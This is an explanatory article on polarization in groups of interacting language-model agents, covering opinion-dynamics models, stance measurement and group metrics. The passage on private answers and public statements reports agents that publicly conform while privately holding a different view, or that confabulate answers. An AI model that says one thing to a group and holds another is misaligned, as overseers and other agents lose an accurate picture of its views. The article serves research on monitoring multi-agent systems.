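# Monitoring and preventing polarization among interacting AI agents

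## What polarization among AI agents is

Polarization among AI agents happens when a group of interacting AI systems moves toward extreme views. The group may split into two opposed camps or move together toward one extreme. An agent here is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that keeps a role or a memory, reads other agents' messages and writes its own. Much of the vocabulary comes from psychologists' earlier descriptions of similar movements in groups of people. Groups of agents can also fail in the opposite way, by agreeing before any of them has tested the shared view.

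### How agents influence one another

Agents influence one another through text. A program collects the messages some agents have just written and pastes them into another agent's prompt, which is the text a language model reads before it answers. That agent writes a revised view, which goes into other agents' prompts in the next round. Nobody retrains the model between rounds, so when an agent changes its position, the same model is responding to a different prompt.

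Ohagi (2024), in *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, used nearly the simplest design possible. Each prompt restated the agent's own position and reason, listed those of other participants, and asked for the agent's position and reason after the discussion. Other designs differ in what they carry over between rounds. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, showed each agent only the latest messages, sorted into separate inboxes for friendly and unfriendly senders. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, included an agent's own recent opinions in its prompt, which gives it an earlier position to hold on to.

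An agent's revised view depends on the messages it reads (its exposure), its persona (the description in its instructions of who it is and what it believes), and leanings the model acquired in training.

The most practical setting is a debate or review team, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise. The agents may agree too early, which makes an error they share look better supported than one model's answer would. But discussion often helps. When El and colleagues gave groups competition mathematics problems, majorities switched from a wrong answer to the correct one more often than the reverse. On political statements, which have no answer key, majorities moved from left to right more often than from right to left.

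Researchers simulate a public by giving agents the personas of citizens and watching their opinions form on a policy. The danger in these simulations is drawing a false conclusion about people. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues had ten agents discuss subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds, with five runs for each of six models. On a scale from -1 to +1, the standard deviation of opinions started at 0.47 and ended at 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.36 with Claude Sonnet 5. A researcher who had tried only one of these two models would have reported either near consensus or lasting disagreement, depending on the model.

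Agent-only social networks such as Moltbook have no assigned question and no last round. A camp there could keep reading its own posts indefinitely, and people might read them too. Ohagi worried that bots might amplify one another's opinions and pass extreme material on to human users.

### Four outcomes

Suppose four agents discuss whether a city should close its center to cars. Each agent's stance is scored from -1 (fully against) to +1 (fully for). The table gives an invented example of each way the discussion might end. Its last two columns use measures from El and colleagues. Net opinion is the mean stance, and conviction is the mean of the squared stances, so strong views on either side increase it.

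| Outcome | Stances before | Stances after | Net opinion after | Conviction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-camp polarization | -0.5, -0.3, +0.3, +0.5 | -0.9, -0.8, +0.8, +0.9 | 0 | 0.73 |
| One-sided shift | +0.2, +0.3, +0.5, +0.6 | +0.8, +0.9, +0.9, +1.0 | +0.9 | 0.82 |
| Moderate consensus | -0.4, +0.1, +0.5, +1.0 | +0.2, +0.3, +0.3, +0.4 | +0.3 | 0.10 |
| Indifference | -0.1, 0, 0, +0.1 | 0, -0.1, +0.1, 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

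A group evenly split between strongly opposed stances and a group that is indifferent both have a mean of zero, but they differ in conviction. Detecting a one-sided shift also requires the starting stances, because a group that began at +0.9 and stayed there would have the same final mean and conviction as one that moved there. A group that compromised at exactly 0 would have the same numbers as an indifferent one, so someone would have to read the messages to tell them apart.

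El and colleagues followed 9,600 groups of 32 agents, built on four fairly small models, through eight rounds of discussion. Most groups began near indifference, and conviction rose with discussion in every setting. The share of groups in consensus also grew round by round. "Consensus" here means strong agreement, so it includes the one-sided shift in the table but not the moderate compromise. The researchers set the cut-offs so that indifference, polarization and consensus each made up about a third of all observations, which makes the trend over the rounds informative but not the overall shares. Each agent's stance was the average of five repeated yes-or-no votes, so a weak opinion in this study means that the agent's answer changed when it was asked again.

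Whether an outcome is bad depends on the question. A group that ends at -1 on the claim that the Earth is flat has shifted to one side and is right. A review team that settles on a moderate verdict may have talked its one correct dissenter out of an objection. Agents also sometimes seem to agree more from a habit of saying yes than from a view about the subject. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) started groups in polarized camps, and every group ended up agreeing with the statement under discussion. The agents accepted agreeing opinions about as readily whether the statement was worded positively or negatively.

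### What discussion does to like-minded people

Social psychologists use "group polarization" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a shift in a group whose members all start on the same side of neutral, and whose mean moves further in the same direction after discussion. In the terms used above, this is a one-sided shift. Researchers first noticed it as a "risky shift", in which people chose riskier options after talking them over. Hundreds of later experiments also found shifts toward caution, leniency in punishment and more extreme politics.

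The two standard explanations are compatible. According to persuasive arguments theory, people who lean the same way usually do so for partly different reasons. Discussion pools these reasons, so each member leaves with more support for their original leaning. According to social comparison theory, members shift toward the pole that the group's norms make more admirable because they want the others to think well of them. If the group values boldness, for example, they shift toward the bolder end.

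*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) describes the best-known political demonstration. In Colorado, 63 citizens met in separate groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative, while disagreement within the groups shrank. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same three researchers, reports that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike, so participants were not just changing what they said in front of others.

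The conversations moved views within each city in a single direction, which widened the gap between the two cities. An operator who runs several separate teams of agents could end up with a divided population in the same way, even if the agents within each team never argue.

The effect does not always occur in people. Gabbay and colleagues had groups of three discuss bets on American football games and found a significant shift toward risk only when the groups favored the stronger team, whereas both standard theories would have predicted a shift whichever team the groups favored. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) cites recent work in which like-minded groups moderated their views when the discussion was suitably structured.

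Group polarization does not carry over neatly to agents either. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reran a classic group-polarization experiment with four agents, whose first ratings were 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from -3 to +3. The agents discussed a question until they agreed and then gave individual ratings again. Over 24 configurations on three models, the mean rating changed by an average of -0.09 points, with a standard deviation of 0.56. In 21 of the 24, the group's final mean fell between 1 and 2, which shows that the agents had compromised. When they were also told to prefer speaking their minds over compromising, they discussed two and a half times as much, but their ratings stayed about the same. One agent started at neutral, so the group was not quite as uniformly like-minded as the definition requires, but this was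 still a fairly direct attempt to produce the human effect, and it did not succeed.

### Three classical models of opinion change

Mathematical models of opinion change are decades older than language models, and researchers now fit them to the records of agent discussions. The simplest is the averaging rule that Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear:

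$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the opinion of agent $i$ in round $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If influence can travel from every agent to every other and each agent gives some weight to its own current view, disagreement eventually disappears.

Real groups often stop short of that. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen therefore added an anchor, a pull back toward the opinion each person held at the start. In the notation of *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), the rule is

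$$x_i(t+1)=(1-\theta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)+\theta_i\,x_i(0)$$

The number $\theta_i$ measures stubbornness. At 0 the rule is DeGroot's, and at 1 the agent never moves.

Take two agents on a scale from 0 to 100, starting at 20 and 80. Each hears only the other and gives equal weight to the other's current opinion and to its own first one, so $\theta$ is 0.5 for both. After one round the first agent is at half of 80 plus half of 20, which is 50, and the second is at 50 as well. In the next round the anchors pull them apart again, to 35 and 65. Then come 42.5 and 57.5, and the swings keep shrinking. The resting point has to satisfy both rules at once:

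$$a=\tfrac12 b+10,\qquad b=\tfrac12 a+40$$

The solution is $a=40$ and $b=60$. Each agent's final opinion is two thirds its own first opinion plus one third the other's. The gap between them started at 60 points and settles at 20, however long they talk. Someone who checked only after the first round would have found them in perfect agreement.

Bounded confidence, the third model, changes who counts. In the version that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, an agent averages only over opinions within some distance $r$ of its own:

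$$x_i(t+1)=\frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j\in N_i(t)}x_j(t),\qquad N_i(t)=\{\,j:\ |x_j(t)-x_i(t)|\le r\,\}$$

With $r=0.5$, agents at -0.8, -0.6, +0.6 and +0.8 move to -0.7, -0.7, +0.7 and +0.7 and stay there. With $r=1.5$, the same four meet at 0 within two rounds. Limited attention can therefore keep two camps apart, although here it also makes their most extreme members slightly milder. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents over ten runs per network. Strong homophily (the tendency to listen to those who already agree) could preserve separate camps, while weak homophily helped groups converge.

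These formulas describe agents only partly. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, found that the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models captured discussions of a deliberately neutral topic. In the electric-vehicle discussions of Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, the Friedkin-Johnsen model fitted best in all five runs for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. For Claude Sonnet 5, the best fit was a model that pushes opinions toward the poles, and for Gemini 3.7 Flash it was mostly one in which all opinions drift toward a single point. The best fit for these two changed on a second issue, the four-day week, so it is probably unwise to treat any of these labels as a fixed property of a language model.

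### What carries a group outward

All three classical models share a limit. A weighted average lies between the smallest and the largest of the numbers that go into it, so averaging alone never takes any agent beyond the group's starting range. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, state this as a formal property of DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen updating and then show agents breaking it. They had three agents diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms over five rounds. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, confidence in the correct disease climbed from 0.60 to 0.93, above any agent's starting value. Confidence overshot the starting range by more than 0.10 in 77% of the Llama runs, against 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. (At a margin of 0.02 all three models did so in about three quarters of runs, so the contrast depends on a threshold that the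 authors chose by hand.)

Averaging can't produce such movement, but new arguments may. If two agents both start at +0.5 for different reasons, each may find the other's reason convincing and move to +0.8, whereas averaging would leave both at +0.5. Persuasive arguments theory describes this in people. Liu and colleagues tried to encourage it in agents with an instruction that made them more willing to accept unfamiliar arguments, but found no reliable shift.

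Repulsion, where an agent hears an opponent and moves further away, would also produce polarization. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) tested five frontier models of the time, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for repulsion by confronting a strongly opinionated agent with a hostile neighbor. The agents either moved toward the neighbor's opinion or stayed where they were.

The evidence for the model's own pull is better. Pokharel and Dantu explain their result by adding a hidden anchor to the averaging rule, a belief the model brings with it that may be far from the agents' first answers. They inferred the anchor from the agents' answers and did not observe it inside the model. The anchor also did not reliably lead agents to the right answer, since Llama's groups reached the correct diagnosis in only 43% of runs, the lowest rate of the three models. *Characterizing Opinion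 Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) likewise adds a bias term, absent from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, that does not depend on the agents' initial opinions. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Yang found that groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 agents finished about 46 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than averaging would predict.

Polarization may also depend on existing divisions. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave ten GPT-4.1 agents firmly opposed personas, the camp in favor of subsidies became more extreme, moving from +0.67 to +0.91. None of the models they tested polarized when the agents started out neutral.

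A group can also become far more extreme without leaving its starting range if some members start out extreme. Suppose three agents start at +0.2, +0.4 and +1.0, the third never moves, and the other two average with no anchor of their own. All three end at +1.0, and averaging alone raises the mean from 0.53 to 1.0. One-sided exposure works similarly, because moderates who hear mostly from the far end of their own side move there. That is how Ohagi's 100 GPT-4 agents, who started evenly spread over five positions, could finish split 55 to 45 between the two poles. Each pole already had twenty agents at the start, so a monitor that checked only for stances outside the starting range would have raised no alarm.

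## Measuring the opinions of agents and the spread of a group

Classical models represent an agent's opinion as a number that changes by a rule. As Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, an agent built on a language model has no such number to read off. Researchers have to derive one from text, using a fixed questionnaire, repeated yes-or-no votes, a second model that scores what the agents write, or clustering of the reasons the agents give. Any of these methods can overstate or understate how divided a group is.

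### Questionnaires

The agent rates several statements about one issue, for instance from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Half the statements favor a proposal and half oppose it, so an agent with a firm view has to agree with some and reject the others. On that scale, subtracting 4 from each rating, flipping the sign for the opposing statements, taking the average and dividing by 3 gives a stance between -1 and +1. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used six statements, three worded each way.

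The opposing statements guard against agents that agree with everything. Suppose an agent rates every statement 6. If all six statements favored the proposal, its stance would come out at +0.67. With three of them reversed it comes out at 0, which is safer but still misleading, since an agent that rated everything 4 would also get 0. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give formulas that keep the two cases apart. With $F$ as the mean rating of the favorable statements and $R$ as the mean rating of the reversed ones, on a scale with midpoint 4,

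$$\text{position}=4+\frac{F-R}{2},\qquad \text{bias}=\frac{F+R}{2}-4$$

An agent with $F=6$ and $R=4$ has a position of 5, which is +0.33 on the scale from -1 to +1, and a bias of one point toward agreeing. Its position would have been +0.67 if measured from the favorable statements alone.

Meyer and colleagues gave a personality inventory to 56 models. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between 20,993 people. Five models gave the same number for every item. The proprietary models had less bias than the open ones, but still had some. These percentages probably overstate the problem for a policy debate, because agents with opposed personas differ much more in their opinions than models differ in personality. If all the agents in a group run on one model, their shared bias would mainly shift the mean, but if the group mixes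 models, differences in bias could be mistaken for disagreement.

Many studies check a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the answers to different items rise and fall together. But alpha can miss models that agree with both a statement and its opposite. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three models did this, by up to 1.5 scale points, even where alpha was acceptable. A better check is whether ratings of the reversed statements fall as ratings of the favorable ones rise.

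Reversed wording doesn't remove every bias in a model's answers. Models can favor an answer because of its place in the list, which is why *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) presented its rating scale with the labels in both orders. They can also favor the socially desirable answer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) found that this effect was large on rating scales across nine models, and much smaller when the models chose between equally desirable statements. The tendency may also grow as a model answers more items in a row, so shorter questionnaires are better.

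Models also use less of the scale than people do. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), the standard deviation of the median model's answers to questions about work performance was 0.55 times the human figure, or about 30% of the human variance. A threshold for "divided" taken from surveys of people could therefore miss a group that is divided by the standards of agents. Comparing groups of agents with each other on the same questionnaire is safer.

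The main drawback of repeated questioning is the number of ratings it produces. Ten agents rating six statements after each of 20 rounds produce 1,200 ratings. The questions can also influence the discussion if they stay in the agent's prompt, because the agent may then try to stay consistent with its earlier ratings. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) avoided this by leaving each opinion question out of the conversation that the agent carried forward.

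### Repeated votes

An agent can instead answer one yes-or-no question several times from the same prompt, as in the study by El and colleagues. If yes counts as +1 and no as -1, the average of five votes has six possible values: -1, -0.6, -0.2, +0.2, +0.6 and +1. Zero is not among them, so even an agent with no view gets a score at least 0.2 above or below zero.

So few votes also add a lot of noise. Imagine a large group of agents that each answer yes or no at random. About one agent in 16 will vote the same way five times and appear fully committed. The average distance from neutral will be about 0.38 and the variance 0.2, although nobody in the group has an opinion. In general, an agent whose votes would average $\mu$ in the long run has a sampling variance of

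$$\frac{1-\mu^2}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of votes. Twenty votes would cut the noise in the random group from 0.2 to 0.05, at four times the price.

More votes would still not measure the strength of a view, since an agent that mildly favors a proposal may say yes every time and score +1. Brockers and colleagues instead read the probabilities that a model assigned to five answers, from -2 to +2. They used the average as the stance and the entropy as a measure of uncertainty:

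$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Entropy can distinguish between agents with the same average stance. An agent that puts all its probability on 0 has the same average stance, 0, as one that spreads it equally over the five answers, but the first has an entropy of 0 bits and the second has 2.32 bits. In three of the six models tested, neutral averages came mostly from spread-out answers. In the other three, including GPT-4o-mini, they came from neutral answers. Agents with higher entropy also tended to shift less predictably in the next round. Some providers don't reveal these probabilities, but an operator can estimate them by asking for the rating many times.

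The wording of a yes-or-no question can also change the answer. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models classification tasks from legal texts, first as a choice between two named answers (such as "valid" and "void") and then as a yes-or-no question about the first answer. In English, the yes-or-no wording made the second answer between 31% and 203% more common. Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no", whatever it means, but the results for questions of the form "Do you disagree that…?" suggest that they lean toward rejecting the proposition, which means answering "no" to the plain question and "yes" to the "disagree" question. GPT-4o had picked the first answer 2,129 times under the neutral wording, so a consistent model would have said no to the "disagree" question just as many times. GPT-4o said no 1,476 times, and the other four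 models also said no less often than consistency required.

The direction of the bias on opinion statements depends on the model. Brockers and colleagues asked about each statement and its negation, and found a strong tendency to agree in Llama-3.1-8B, a tendency to disagree in Qwen2.5-7B, and almost none in GPT-4o-mini or Grok 4.1 Fast. An operator can detect agents that say yes to both by taking half the votes on the statement and half on its negation. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) also randomized the order of "Yes" and "No" for each decision, which requires no extra queries.

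### A second model as scorer

Another model can score the messages that agents write during a discussion. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) did this for networks of 30 agents. After the run, a model from a different family read the written opinions and placed each on a scale from -1 to +1. The agents never saw a question or a score, so the measurement could not influence them. Nasim and Fay also kept the texts, so anyone can rescore them later with a better model. Scoring requires one reading per text, and they reduced this work by scoring texts in batches of twenty.

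Each batch also contained two anchor texts whose stance was already known. If the scorer scored an anchor incorrectly, the researchers repeated the batch or marked its scores as missing. A larger model from the scorer's family then rescored 320 texts, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93. Correlation doesn't detect a constant difference between scorers, such as one placing every text 0.2 further toward "for". Krippendorff's alpha, which falls when there is such a difference, was 0.92. Two models from one family might still lean the same way, and nobody compared these scores with human judgments.

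Nasim and Fay assigned each agent an opening attitude, and the scores of the opening texts differed from it by 0.15 on average. Some of that error came from the agents' writing rather than the scoring. If such errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, they add about 0.035 to the variance of a group. This hardly matters for camps at +0.9 and -0.9, whose variance is 0.81, but it is more than three times the variance of camps at +0.1 and -0.1, which is 0.01.

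Recording unreadable replies as 0 can make a group look more divided than it is. If ten agents all hold an opinion of +0.9 and a program records two garbled replies as 0, the variance rises from 0 to 0.13 and two of the agents wrongly appear neutral. Nasim and Fay treated such readings as missing and excluded them.

Scoring also fails when agents hedge. In a pilot where agents chose their own opening opinions, all of them hedged and every text scored 0.00. An operator cannot instead assume that an agent holds the position in its instructions. When Nasim and Fay told Claude Sonnet 5 to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism, the model argued the opposite in 97% of its messages.

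For questions with more than two sides, one number per text is not enough. *GraphWake* (Bu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to score each text separately against every position in the discussion, then checked a random selection of the scores by hand.

### Clustering the reasons

Stance scores don't record why an agent holds its view. If five reviewers reject a plan for the same reason, the team has found only one objection. A program can detect this overlap by converting each stated reason into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and then grouping the reasons whose embeddings are close. This takes little compute, and nobody has to list the possible positions beforehand.

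The clusters can be hard to interpret. "Subsidies cut emissions" and "subsidies do not cut emissions" share most of their words and may end up in the same cluster. *A More Advanced Group Polarization Measurement Approach Based on LLM-Based Agents* (Liu, Zhang and Ding, 2024) adds that clustering does poorly at separating real opinions from advertisements and neutral remarks, and does not show how the groups regard each other. Signs of failure are clusters that mix opposite stances, or clusters whose membership changes a lot when the number of clusters goes from three to four.

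Liu, Zhang and Ding designed an alternative method for human social media. Language models identify the camps, then record for each comment the author's camp, the camp the comment is aimed at, and how warm or hostile it is. It is useful to measure hostility separately because two camps can disagree completely and stay polite. But when a comment did not reveal its author's camp, the method assigned one at random, in proportion to the camps already known. If there were many such comments, the hostility scores would partly reflect those guesses.

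### Private answers and public statements

An agent can express one opinion to its group and another when asked separately. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) recorded both in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo agents national personas and questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. Each agent first answered alone and was told that other participants would not see its answer. Five agents then discussed the question, and each answered alone again.

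The three answers together distinguish outcomes that look alike in a transcript. The table shows this for an agent that starts out opposed.

| Private answer before | Public statement | Private answer after | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | Favor | Oppose | The agent conformed in public only |
| Oppose | Favor | Favor | The change lasted beyond the discussion |
| Oppose | Oppose | Favor | The agent changed, but the transcript does not show it |
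| Oppose | Oppose | An answer nobody had given | Neither the agent's first answer nor the discussion explains the last one |

Baltaji and colleagues give an example of the third kind of debate. The Italian agent opposed Ukraine's membership in private before the debate and argued against it during the debate, but favored it when asked alone afterwards. A monitor that read only the messages would have recorded the agent as still opposed.

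The researchers call the first row conformity. It sometimes began before anyone else had spoken, as the agent that opened the discussion often departed from its private answer after seeing only which nationalities were taking part. They call the fourth row confabulation. It accounted for 15.59% of the final private answers after debates, even though the debate prompt told agents to defend their perspective, and 8.85% after collaborative discussions. Agents also spoke as a nationality other than their own in 3.12% of debate messages and 0.26% of collaborative ones.

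Some of this may be randomness. Even when all five agents had agreed in private beforehand, 29% gave a different private answer after the debate. Baltaji and colleagues did not question agents twice without a discussion in between, so we can't tell how many would have changed their answers anyway. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also weak by current standards, and its rates are a poor guide to those of newer models. Both kinds of answer are still worth recording, because other agents react to public statements, while private answers show whether a change persists once the agent is no longer addressing the group. "Private" describes only the prompt, and a private answer is not necessarily closer to what the model would do in another setting.

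### From single stances to a group

Once every agent has a stance $x_i$ between -1 and +1, a few formulas summarize a group of $n$ agents. Variance is the average squared distance from the net opinion $\bar x$:

$$\bar x=\frac1n\sum_i x_i,\qquad V=\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2$$

Extremity, $E$, is the average distance from neutral, and $C$ is conviction:

$$E=\frac1n\sum_i |x_i|,\qquad C=\frac1n\sum_i x_i^2=V+\bar x^2$$

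Conviction gives more weight to the strongest stances than extremity does. If ten agents all stand at +0.5, extremity is 0.5 and conviction is 0.25. If five stand at 0 and five at +1, extremity is still 0.5 but conviction is 0.5. As the formula shows, the variance and the net opinion are enough to calculate conviction.

The Esteban-Ray index measures the separation of camps. Bu and colleagues adapted it to two camps, one on each side of neutral:

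$$ER=\pi_+\,\pi_-\,(\pi_++\pi_-)\,|\mu_+-\mu_-|$$

Here $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of agents with positive and negative stances, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean stances of the two camps. Five agents at +0.9 and five at -0.9 give an index of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1.8 = 0.45. The index has a maximum of 0.5 and is 0 when either camp is empty.

The bimodality coefficient is meant to detect two peaks in a distribution. For large samples it is

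$$BC=\frac{g^2+1}{k}$$

where $g$ is the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and $k$ the kurtosis (how much of its variation comes from values far from the mean):

$$g=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^3}{V^{3/2}},\qquad k=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^4}{V^2}$$

By convention, a value above 0.555 counts as evidence of two peaks. The table applies all six measures to invented groups of ten.

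| Ten agents | Net opinion | Variance | Extremity | Conviction | Esteban-Ray | Bimodality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at +0.9 | +0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | undefined |
| Nine at +0.9, one at -0.9 | +0.72 | 0.29 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Five at +0.9, five at -0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Five at +0.5, five at -0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Five at +0.1, five at -0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |
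| Evenly spaced from -0.9 to +0.9 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Some software divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when it calculates variance, which would turn the 0.81 in the third row into 0.90. For groups this small, a report should state which divisor it uses.

### Where single measures mislead

Variance does not detect a one-sided shift. Suppose five agents start at +0.1 and five at +0.5, and all ten end at +0.9. The variance falls from 0.04 to 0, which on its own looks like a group settling its differences, but extremity rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The Esteban-Ray index also misses the shift, because it is 0 both before and after. Nasim and Fay observed a milder version in groups that no campaign had tried to influence. Over 20 runs for each of eight claims, the variance fell by 29–45% on every claim, while the mean moved by between -0.15 and +0.15, depending on the claim.

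*Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) calls the variance of opinions "polarization" and their extremity "extremization". It reports both because variance measures disagreement, while extremity measures intensity whether or not the agents agree. Under these definitions, a group that has moved together to one pole has become less polarized.

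Extremity has the opposite limitation, since it is 0.9 for the unanimous group, the group with one dissenter and the evenly divided group. Comparing it with net opinion helps, because the two have the same size when no agents are on opposite sides of neutral. For the evenly divided group, extremity is 0.9 and net opinion is 0.

Variance can also be higher for a group that most people would call less polarized. It is 0.33 for the evenly spaced group but 0.25 for the two tight camps at +0.5 and -0.5. The Esteban-Ray index is 0.25 for both groups because it uses only the size and mean of each camp, not the spread within it. The index is also sensitive to small movements across neutral. With nine agents at +0.8 and one at +0.05, the index is 0, but it rises to 0.08 if the last agent moves to -0.05.

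The bimodality coefficient performs badly at distinguishing camps from an even spread in small groups. For any group with only two distinct stances, the kurtosis $k$ equals $g^2+1$ exactly, where $g$ is the skewness, so the coefficient is 1. Camps at +0.1 and -0.1 therefore get the same value as camps at +0.9 and -0.9, and so does an otherwise unanimous group with a single dissenter. The conventional threshold for bimodality is 5/9, or about 0.556, which is the coefficient of a flat distribution. Ten evenly spaced agents have a coefficient of 0.56, slightly above the threshold, even though their stances do not form two peaks.

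Chen and colleagues use a version with a correction for sample size:

$$BC=\frac{g^2+1}{\kappa+\frac{3(n-1)^2}{(n-2)(n-3)}}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3). With the usual small-sample estimates of $g$ and $\kappa$, the ten evenly spaced agents now get 0.32, well below the threshold. An even split gets 0.57, barely above it, and the group with one dissenter gets 0.77, so a lone dissenter would look like stronger evidence of two camps than an even split would.

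The ambiguity remains in larger groups. Chen and colleagues placed five extremist agents, instructed never to change their position, in a population of 104 and averaged the results over three random seeds. With GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, the coefficient ended at 0.65 or more because most agents had moved to one pole while a minority stayed nearer the center. A reader relying on the threshold alone would have mistaken this one-sided shift for a split into two camps.

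It is worth calculating each measure both with and without the agents whose stances never change, because those stances count toward the group's average. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the average rating moved 2.83 points on a seven-point scale after ten extremists joined the 104 agents. About 0.33 points of that came from the extremists' own fixed ratings, and the rest came from agents that changed their ratings. When the other agents barely change, the fixed ones can account for much of the apparent shift.

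### A minimum record

No single number covers all of these cases, but a short list does, and most of it can be calculated from the same set of stances:

- Each agent's private stance before the first message and after every round. The persona's assigned position is not a reliable substitute for a measured opening stance.
- Each agent's public messages, stored in full. They show what the other agents read, reveal conformity when set beside the private answers, and allow rescoring if the first scorer turns out to be biased.
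- Net opinion, with its sign. It shows which way the group is moving.
- Extremity. It rises in a one-sided shift even while disagreement shrinks.
- Variance. It separates a unanimous group from a divided one with the same extremity, and conviction follows from it and net opinion.
- The size and mean stance of the camp on each side of neutral, from which the Esteban-Ray index follows. They show whether the disagreement is between opponents or between mild and strong supporters of the same side.
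- A plot of the individual stances. In a group of ten it takes seconds to read, and it distinguishes two camps from an even spread more reliably than the bimodality coefficient.
- The number of missing readings and of contradictory answers, such as agreement with both a statement and its opposite. If either rises during a run, a change in the other measures may come from the instrument and not from the agents.

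## Checking a planned group for conditions that favor polarization

Before any agent writes a message, an operator can check who will read whom, the agents' starting positions, their instructions, the size of the group, and what the agents will remember about one another. Ohagi first proposed monitoring such factors and treated them partly as a security problem. An attacker could use any setting that changes the group's final positions.

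Ohagi had 100 agents discuss whether AI should have human rights. In each discussion, all the agents ran on the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Twenty agents started at each of five possible stances. In each of ten turns, every agent read the opinions of five others and then restated its own. Ohagi ran each setting three times. Ohagi also ran a Japanese version and tested a second question, whether students who finish a master's degree should go on to a doctorate or find a job.

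### Who reads whom

Ohagi's program did not choose the five opinions evenly. Stances ran from -2 to +2, with +2 meaning that AI absolutely must not have rights. For an agent with a stance $s_i$ above zero, the chance of reading a peer with stance $s_j$ depended on the weight

$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(s_j-s_i)}}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the program favors peers who are on the agent's side but more extreme. Agents below zero follow the mirror image of this rule, and neutral agents mostly read other neutral agents. For an agent at +1, the weights are:

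| Peer's stance | Weight at α = 0.5 | Weight at α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.622 | 0.731 |
| +1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.378 | 0.269 |
| -1 | 0.269 | 0.119 |
| -2 | 0.182 | 0.047 |

A peer at +2 has about 15 times the weight of a peer at -2 when the setting is 1.0, and about 3.4 times when it is 0.5. If the group is evenly spread over the five stances, the opinions this agent reads average about +1.05 at 1.0 and +0.57 at 0.5. An agent that simply averaged them would therefore keep about the same stance with the setting at 1.0 and become milder with it at 0.5.

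GPT-4 agents did neither. In English, a setting of 1.0 produced the 55-to-45 split between the two extremes mentioned earlier, with the larger camp against AI rights. At 0.5, 99 of the 100 agents ended at the extreme against AI rights. Weakening the echo chamber replaced two-camp polarization with a one-sided shift, which an operator might consider worse. Settings of 0.1 and -0.1 gave much the same results as 0.5, even though -0.1 slightly favors exposure to opposing views. Ohagi's explanation is that each model favors a particular stance on each topic, and that a group with mixed exposure converges on it.

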